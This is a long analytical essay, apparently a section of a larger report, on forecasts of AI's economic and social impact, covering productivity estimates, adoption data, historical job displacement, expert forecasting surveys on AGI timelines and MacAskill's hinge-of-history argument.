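The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known low forecast that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He relied on a standard result in economics, that when some tasks become cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated both the share and the saving from earlier studies.

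1. AI could do or assist with tasks that make up about 20% of American work, weighted by pay.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of work.
3. Where firms do use AI, it saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over ten years.

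This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers. He expected GDP to rise more, by about 1% to 1.6%, because firms would also invest in new equipment.

Each input is open to challenge. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system, while language models come ready-made and cost much less to try. The 27% is an average of two experiments with early chatbots, one on writing and one on customer support. Modest errors compound because Acemoglu multiplies his inputs. If the share of exposed tasks, the share that is profitable and the saving were each twice as large, the gain would be eight times as large, or 5.3% over ten years, which is about 0.5 percentage points a year.

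Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did a similar exercise later in 2024. They questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti. Careful economists therefore disagree about whether AI's effect will be barely visible in the statistics or about half as strong as that of the computer boom.

The most important assumption in Acemoglu's calculation is that AI only makes existing tasks cheaper. He left out new science and gave little weight to new products because he thought neither was likely to matter much within ten years. That may be right for a forecast that ends in 2034, but the assumption makes his result nearly useless for judging what the world will look like in 2066 or 2101, since both the growth after 1870 and the case for a compressed century depend on new discoveries.

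Later data can't yet test Acemoglu's estimate directly, because statisticians revise national productivity figures by more than 0.07 points. An effect large enough to show up in such noisy figures would already be well above his estimate. The economist Alex Imas first found no trace of AI in the aggregate data. He changed his mind after a large upward revision, in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, but did not treat the question as settled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence for the whole economy as "early and mixed".

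### How much people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a representative sample of American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports on the special questions about AI that the bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. About 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business, and firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months, so the expectation was about right.

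Larger firms use AI more, and 32% of employees work for a firm that uses it. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services use it. But 57% of the firms with AI use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales. A shop counts as a user if its owner has a chatbot draft advertisements, even if the rest of the business runs as before.

Surveys of individuals show much wider use. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of respondents used generative AI at work or at home by May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week, but only a quarter of them, or about one respondent in six, used it every day.

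Both sides cite adoption figures. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they did most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that releasing a product to everyone at once is different from changing how people work. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT also took about another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, but growth later sped up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

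Hours of use are a better measure of AI's spread than numbers of users. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used it. They estimated that this could raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which assumes that AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20% of people after three years, but a computer was expensive and its owner tended to use it a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC if one counts hours, but the range in the 2024 estimate is too wide to determine whether it did.

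Software developers use AI as heavily as anyone, so bottlenecks should be easiest to see in their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding and a 1.3-fold rise in releases would mean that coding is only about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than 56% unless testing, review and deciding what to build also sped up. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have been worthless. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern of a large gain in one step and a small gain in the finished product.

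### How quickly earlier technologies displaced workers

In May 2026 The Economist reviewed how fast new technologies have destroyed jobs and found no case in which one spread quickly enough to cause lasting mass unemployment (Infobae published the review in Spanish). The share of English workers in farming has fallen since the 16th century without ever collapsing. Tractors appeared in America early in the 20th century, but farm employment there took generations to decline.

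Steam spread slowly too. In 1830, all the steam engines in Britain had a combined power of about 160,000 horsepower, as much as 1,000 ordinary modern cars. The mix of British jobs barely changed before the 1850s, and the number of people in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Even fast change need not hurt workers. In the middle of the 20th century, Americans' jobs shifted between industries and occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and many people remember those years for their rising wages.

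National totals like these can hide much harm. The Economist plays down the machine-breaking of the early 19th century because England had more unrest later, when wages were rising, but that doesn't refute Caprettini and Voth's evidence that threshing machines helped to cause riots. In a more recent case, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities where AT&T replaced its telephone operators with automatic switching between 1920 and 1940. Ten years later, the women who had lost these jobs were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be out of work or in worse-paid occupations. Younger women who would once have become operators found other work, such as secretarial jobs, at about the usual rate.

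The first losses from AI may instead be falling on people at the start of their careers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare workers by age and by how much of their job AI could do. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they estimated that the young workers' employment was 19% below that of their peers.

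Other causes may account for some of the gap. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates rose in 2022, and The Economist points out that American graduates were already struggling before ChatGPT. The 2025 study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had had no measurable effect on earnings or hours by 2024.

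A gap among new workers fits the history of slow displacement. Farming shrank largely because farmers' children did other work, so few farmers lost their jobs to tractors. If AI shrinks occupations in the same way, the adult born in 1986 could keep his profession until he retires, while the child born in 2021, who will look for a first job around 2043, could be unable to enter it.

The Economist's historical argument also has a gap. Displaced workers found new jobs because there were always tasks that people did better than machines, and AI able to do nearly all work would remove that advantage. In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to 3 million by 1960, because engines could do almost everything they did and no new work appeared for them. But that decline took about 45 years,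 so the comparison supports pessimism about where AI might lead more than it supports forecasts of sudden change.

### Replies to the slow view

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to redesign the factory around it. It could rewrite old software, draft new procedures, train staff and answer their questions, which would shorten the stages that delayed earlier technologies. Newman suggests that AI may be flexible enough to fit an existing job, so firms would not need to rearrange the job first. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower rivals, as Uber did when it ignored taxi regulations.

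Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped electric motors would be a drop-in replacement for steam engines, and were disappointed. He and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up most of the easy steps, so the remaining steps tend to depend on regulation or other people's agreement. In some fields, extra output may not even help. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer documents, neither the clients nor the courts gain much. These are good reasons to expect delay in law and medicine, but they apply much less to a firm that sells software or runs a call centre, where few rules would prevent the use of an AI system that works.

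Forecasts of what AI cannot do have a poor record lately. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's interests, so the prediction may survive on a strict reading, but the result makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

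Faster progress in AI does not necessarily mean faster effects on society. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Narayanan says that nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists still outperform AI, yet official projections show the profession growing for decades. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast scenario *AI 2027*, forecast what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his forecast eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

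*AI is not normal technology*, another reply, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects are gradual at first but objects that this doesn't show AI will go on resembling earlier technologies. Electricity is also a reason for caution about judging from a slow start, because its large effects came late. A weak effect from AI in 2026 would be consistent with the start of a transition as large as electricity's, or with AI turning out to matter less than the internet.

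The slow view is compatible with AI being the largest change in many people's lives. Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganized work a couple of decades from now. If that happens by 2046, the adult born in 1986 will be 60 and the child born in 2021 will be 25, and both may well rank AI above any other change they have seen. But an effect on the scale of electricity would not clearly exceed the changes an American born in 1890 lived through. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is therefore a much better argument against the claim that AI will be the largest change in any lifetime so far than against the claim that it will be the largest in the lives of many people alive today.

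### Observations that would favour each side

Both accounts allow for rapid progress in AI models, so new test scores won't show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, so the first few years are an easy test of their view too. The following measures should distinguish the two accounts by the mid-2030s.

| Measure | If AI spreads slowly | If change is very fast |
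|---|---|---|
| Working hours in which people use AI | A gradual rise over decades | Well over half within a few years |
| Finished software compared with code written | Releases stay far behind | Releases catch up as AI takes over testing and review |
| Decisions in hospitals and courts | A person still approves nearly all of them | AI makes many of them alone |
| Employment | Fewer young people enter exposed jobs | Large losses in many industries at once |
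| American income per person | Growth stays at or below 2.5% a year | Growth stays above 2.5% for years and keeps rising |

The Economist expects any large wave of job losses to come in a recession, when firms cut the jobs they can do without. At first it would be hard to tell whether AI or the recession was the cause, and the better evidence would be whether firms hired again in the recovery.

Evidence that AI was improving itself with little human help would count strongly against the slow view, as its proponents accept, but only if the effects also spread beyond the laboratory. Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that the slowest tasks, such as building, nursing and running experiments, are the ones to watch, because rapid progress there would remove the weak links that hold back the rest.

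Disappointing figures over the next few years would be evidence against the fastest forecasts, but only weak evidence about the long run. About 16 years after electric motors reached American factories, they still supplied very little of the factories' power. The same interval after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ends in 2038, when the adult born in 1986 will be 52.

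## What forecasters expect within the lifetimes of today's children and adults

Researchers have asked experts how likely the fast and slow accounts of AI are, and most answers fall between the two. Experts on one monthly panel give AI about a one-in-three chance of matching the impact of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040. Most economists in a separate survey expect American output to grow by about 2.5% a year, even in the late 2040s.

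### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project involves more than one side of the debate. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, co-wrote the paper.

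Each question comes with background figures and a rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters give numbers and explain them in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute also ties their pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest answers. Under one simple rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 for answering 100%. But nobody can score a forecast about 2040 for another 14 years, so the incentive is much weaker for long-term questions.

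### AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040

In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Each forecaster divides 100% probability among the levels, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages from the 2026 survey.

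| AI's level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower (the remainder) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The public expected less than experts did. Murphy and colleagues also give the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so levels 9 and 10 together roughly match transformative AI as Open Philanthropy defines it. Experts gave those two levels a combined probability of 32% in the first survey and 35% in the second.

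The institute also compared the answers of people who took part both times, so changes in membership can't explain the differences. The mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The level that people thought most likely changed more. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common choice among superforecasters.

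For the adult born in 1986, AI at level 8 would only match the internet. It would have to reach level 9 to clearly exceed it, and experts give that a 35% chance by 2040, when he turns 54. The child born in 2021 has always had the internet, so level 8 might be enough to make AI the largest technological change of her life. Experts give level 8 or higher a 70% chance by 2040, when she turns 19. After 2040, both would still have decades left in which AI could move up the scale or something else could overtake it.

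### An error in reporting another question

The first survey also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the average expert's probability for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected the paper and its post *Introducing LEAP*, where a comment credits the blogger titotal with a full account of the mistake.

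The two questions can have very different answers. If a forecaster thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely, she might expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, more than twice the chance she gives to rapid progress. Some panelists probably overlooked the distinction, as the institute's own writers did, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. The institute chose the odd wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them.

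The correction did not change the Technological Richter Scale results, which the institute describes as likelihoods. But that question has a related weakness, because people will have to judge AI's level in 2040 with no official source to settle it. If some forecasters imagined how a divided panel would vote, they would have spread their percentages over more levels than they thought plausible, and the 11% for level 10 could be too high. Any such confusion probably affected both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, so it would distort the change between them less.

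### Growth forecasts, even with rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by asking people to assume a scenario and then forecast the economy under it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

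The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or even days, and can replace any freelance programmer, paralegal or clerk. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

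The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in American GDP in the late 2040s. The last column assumes that growth under the rapid scenario continues for 80 years while the population grows by 0.3% a year. The forecasters did not make this assumption, but it allows a comparison with past lifetimes.

| | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Rise in income per person over 80 years at the rapid rate |
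|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 12-fold |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18-fold |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 27-fold |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 49-fold |

All of these medians are far below explosive growth of 30% a year. But the economists' 3.5% would mean growth of about 3.2% per person, faster than the leading economy has ever sustained. Over 80 years, income per person would rise 12-fold, almost three times the rise that the American born in 1890 saw. The rise under the AI professionals' figure would exceed even South Korea's roughly 40-fold increase since the Korean War. Even the economists' main forecast of 2.5%, which sounds ordinary, would multiply income per person by almost six over 80 years.

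Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Many also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that rapid progress could itself hold back growth if large numbers of people left the workforce or society became unstable.

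Slow diffusion is a good explanation for low growth up to 2030, since in the scenario AI reaches these abilities only at the end of that period. By the late 2040s the explanation is weaker, because businesses would have had almost twenty years to use machines that surpass people at most work, including much of the work of reorganizing a firm. Yet the typical economist gave growth only about a 10% chance of exceeding 7% a year in this scenario. Karger and colleagues contrast such forecasts with that of Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimated in 2024 that if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly, explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

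Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. Growth forecasts spread out when everyone assumed the same rapid scenario, whereas they should have moved closer together if people disagreed mainly about AI's abilities. In the economists' combined forecast for growth up to 2030, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 0.7% to 4.6% under their own expectations about AI, and from 1.2% to 6.4% under the rapid scenario.

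People's lives could change a great deal even with growth of 3.5%. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Someone who lost their profession at age 55 might well consider that the largest economic change of their life, whatever happened to average income.

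### The chance of AGI within a lifetime

In the 2026 survey, the expert panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defines this as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

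The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts put the chance of this happening at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

| By | Chance of AGI | Age of the adult born in 1986 | Age of the child born in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 53 | 18 |
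| 2050 | 40% | 64 | 29 |
| 2065 | 60% | 79 | 44 |
| The end of 2099 | 80% | – | 78 |

The adult therefore has roughly a 60% chance of seeing AGI by age 80, and the child has about an 80% chance. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The multiplication is only approximate because the medians may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

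- one expert gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 90% chance that it comes by 2065;
- a second gives 80% and 30%;
- a third gives 30% and 75%.

Multiplying the medians, 80% and 75%, gives 60%. But the three experts' individual probabilities for AGI by 2065 are about 86%, 24% and 23%, with a median of 24%. Multiplying the medians would give the correct median if everyone who thought AGI more likely also expected it sooner. That is probably close to the truth, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

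AGI as defined here could also exist for years without transforming society. It might not be able to build a house or nurse a patient, and firms and governments would still have to adopt it. Factories took about 36 years to get half their power from electric motors. If ordinary life took as long to change after AGI, AGI would have to arrive by 2030 for the adult to experience the change by age 80. Based on the experts' forecasts, the chance of that is well below 20%. For the child, AGI could arrive as late as 2065, so her chance would be about 60%. If the delay were 16 years instead, the adult's chance would be 40%.

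But AI might also transform society before it met this definition of AGI. The experts seem to think so, since they give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040 but only about a 20% chance of becoming AGI by 2039. They may expect an industrial revolution from systems that fall short of the best professionals in some occupations. They may also have picked levels on the scale more casually than they picked dates.

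### Harm and relationships

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress up to 2030 is slow | If progress up to 2030 is rapid |
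|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the child would face about a one-in-ten chance of such a catastrophe by age 79. Without assuming either scenario, the experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An event near the lower limit would be terrible for the people involved but would barely affect most other people.

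The spring survey also covered changes that income figures don't measure. About 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on such relationships, so a loss of this kind can't be compared with what people lost in the Industrial Revolution.

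### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier years, so the forecast dates can be compared across surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

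| Survey | Year by which the researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the latest date the adult would be 56 and the child 21.

The researchers expect faster progress than the monthly panel does. On the panel's figures, the overall chance of AGI does not pass 50% until about 2057, even though the panel's definition of AGI does not require physical work. The gap may exist partly because AGI counts as having arrived only once most panelists agree that it exists, and partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. But panelists from different professions gave similar forecasts on other questions, so the mix of professions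 may explain less of the gap than expected.

The wording of the question has an even larger effect. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098, when the child would be 77 and the adult 112. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that did every task better and more cheaply would take another 56 years to master every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. The 2042 date alone is therefore an incomplete summary of what researchers expect.

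Survey respondents each give a few combinations of year and probability, such as a 10% chance within 20 years. To turn these answers into a single date, an analyst has to draw a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, write that many leading researchers expect AI to have a greater impact than all previous technological revolutions because it could automate AI research. Of the 25 researchers they interviewed, 20 named that automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these views are across the field.

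### Who answers, and how accurate they have been

Most experts contacted for these surveys don't take part. The monthly panel recruited 280 of the about 4,000 people on its lists (7%), including only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but 147 finished, and the final sample includes just two of the well-known economists they had hoped to include. AI Impacts had a 10% response rate, and because it finds people through published papers, it probably misses many researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less.

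*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The panel and the growth survey both adjust for this by giving more weight to groups that responded less often. Karger and colleagues, for example, had too many junior and European economists, so they corrected for experience and region. These adjustments hardly changed the main results, but they can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how exciting a person finds AI.

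The experts who did answer disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10%. The median can look precise even when few experts are confident in it.

Recent evidence suggests that the median expert underestimates what AI can do. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small (33% meant solving five of 15 problems), but the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated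 progress on three other tests.

In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

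If experts make the same mistake about AGI, it will probably arrive earlier than they expect. This would affect the adult's chance of seeing it more than the child's. Moving all the dates ten years earlier would raise his chance of seeing AGI by age 80 from about 60% to between 60% and 80%, but would hardly change hers, because she has much more time. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would still not settle how much AI will change the economy, since economists disagreed even more when they all assumed rapid progress.

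Short-term accuracy does not yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

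## Reasons to discount claims that one's own time is exceptional

A claim that one's own time is exceptional can seem doubtful even before anyone examines the evidence. If history goes on long enough, nearly everyone lives at an ordinary point in it, and people at ordinary points have often thought their time was exceptional. This is a strong objection to the claim that we live at the most important moment of all time, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI will be the largest change within a lifetime.

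### One chance in 100 million

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defined this claim precisely and argued against it. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then, instead of investing it for later. He takes the claim to mean that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

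Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption. A Scot who knows nothing about her own wit should think she has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Now suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come, and count the top million as the most influential. The chance of being one of them is

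1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

MacAskill thinks the total could be far larger. He estimates that if people settled one in every thousand stars in our galaxy, a trillion trillion people would follow us, and the chance would fall to one in a million trillion.

Evidence can overcome a low starting probability. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × Bayes factor,

where the Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 11 million. A medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, so it would take about 15 independent trials, all with the same result, to reach 11 million. The arguments for the hinge claim are informal and mostly about technologies that don't exist yet, and MacAskill doubts that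 they deserve more weight than one good trial.

William MacAskill calls the claim that we live at the "hinge of history", its most influential time, "fishy" as well as unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, but a pack in perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at such a time should suspect their own reasoning. If bad reasoning leads one person in a thousand to that conclusion, and one in 100 million is in that position, the people who are wrong outnumber those who are right by 100,000 to one.

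MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, counts centuries instead of people and starts from a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. MacAskill guessed that in at least one of the past hundred centuries, people would have had seemingly strong evidence that they lived at the most influential time. His candidates include the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the start of the Industrial Revolution. If one century in a hundred produces such evidence by mistake, our evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he said felt "very made-up".

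### Disputes about the starting probability

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, disputed MacAskill's starting probability in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome that starting probability, but argued that early centuries should get a larger share of the probability than late ones, because some decisive events, such as human extinction, prevent anything later from being decisive.

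Ord used the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for this century. But Ord would rather count lives than years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century amounts to roughly a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to about 5%. A variant of the rule that he prefers gives 2.5%.

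The blogger Scott Alexander uses a similar figure, 7%, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which replies to the writer Freddie deBoer's argument that nobody should expect to live at a special time. Alexander says 7% is how surprising it should be if the apocalypse comes in one's own lifetime. He doesn't treat it as the overall chance of that, because the apocalypse might be millions of years away, after trillions more people have lived.

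MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. By that rule, the first person should have thought it 50% likely that she would be the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He added that MacAskill's method goes too far, because it gives extinction this century almost no chance before anyone has looked at the risks. Ord admitted that his own method also has an awkward result, since when time is counted in centuries it gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the decisive event would not have happened already.

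Another commenter attributed part of the disagreement to the difference between when something first happens and when it happens most. The first year in which someone was called Steve probably came early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time. Ord's rule suits extinction, which resembles the first Steve. The most influential century, like the year with the most Steves, could come at any time, although centuries with many firsts may well be more influential than others.

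Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the argument assumes humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. Parfit thought our time mattered largely because humanity might not survive it. If the future population is uncertain, one should average the chance of being the most influential person over the possible futures, rather than divide 1 by the average population. Suppose there will be either 10 people or a million, with equal probability. The average population is about 500,000, which suggests a chance of 1 in 500,000. But the chance is 1 in 10 if there are only 10 people, so the correct answer is about 1 in 20.

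In a real-world example, Mogensen assumes a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. The chance that someone alive today is among the million most influential people now alive or still to come is then at least 1 in 77,000. That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

### Whether every view of the future is strange

Karnofsky writes that this kind of suspicion was probably the main reason he doubted his own view for years. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he answers that the alternatives are just as strange. He thinks that this century people could develop the technology to settle the galaxy. Someone more cautious might expect it to take 100,000 years, but on a chart of the galaxy's whole history the gap between the two dates is narrower than a pixel. In both cases, we live at the very start of the brief period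 in which an almost lifeless galaxy fills with life.

A sceptic might say that nobody will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky puts the probability of this at more than 50%, for reasons such as extinction or some unknown obstacle to space travel, but denies that anyone can be nearly certain of it. He also notes that the galaxy looks empty, which suggests to him that intelligent life is extremely rare and that our situation is unusual whatever happens next.

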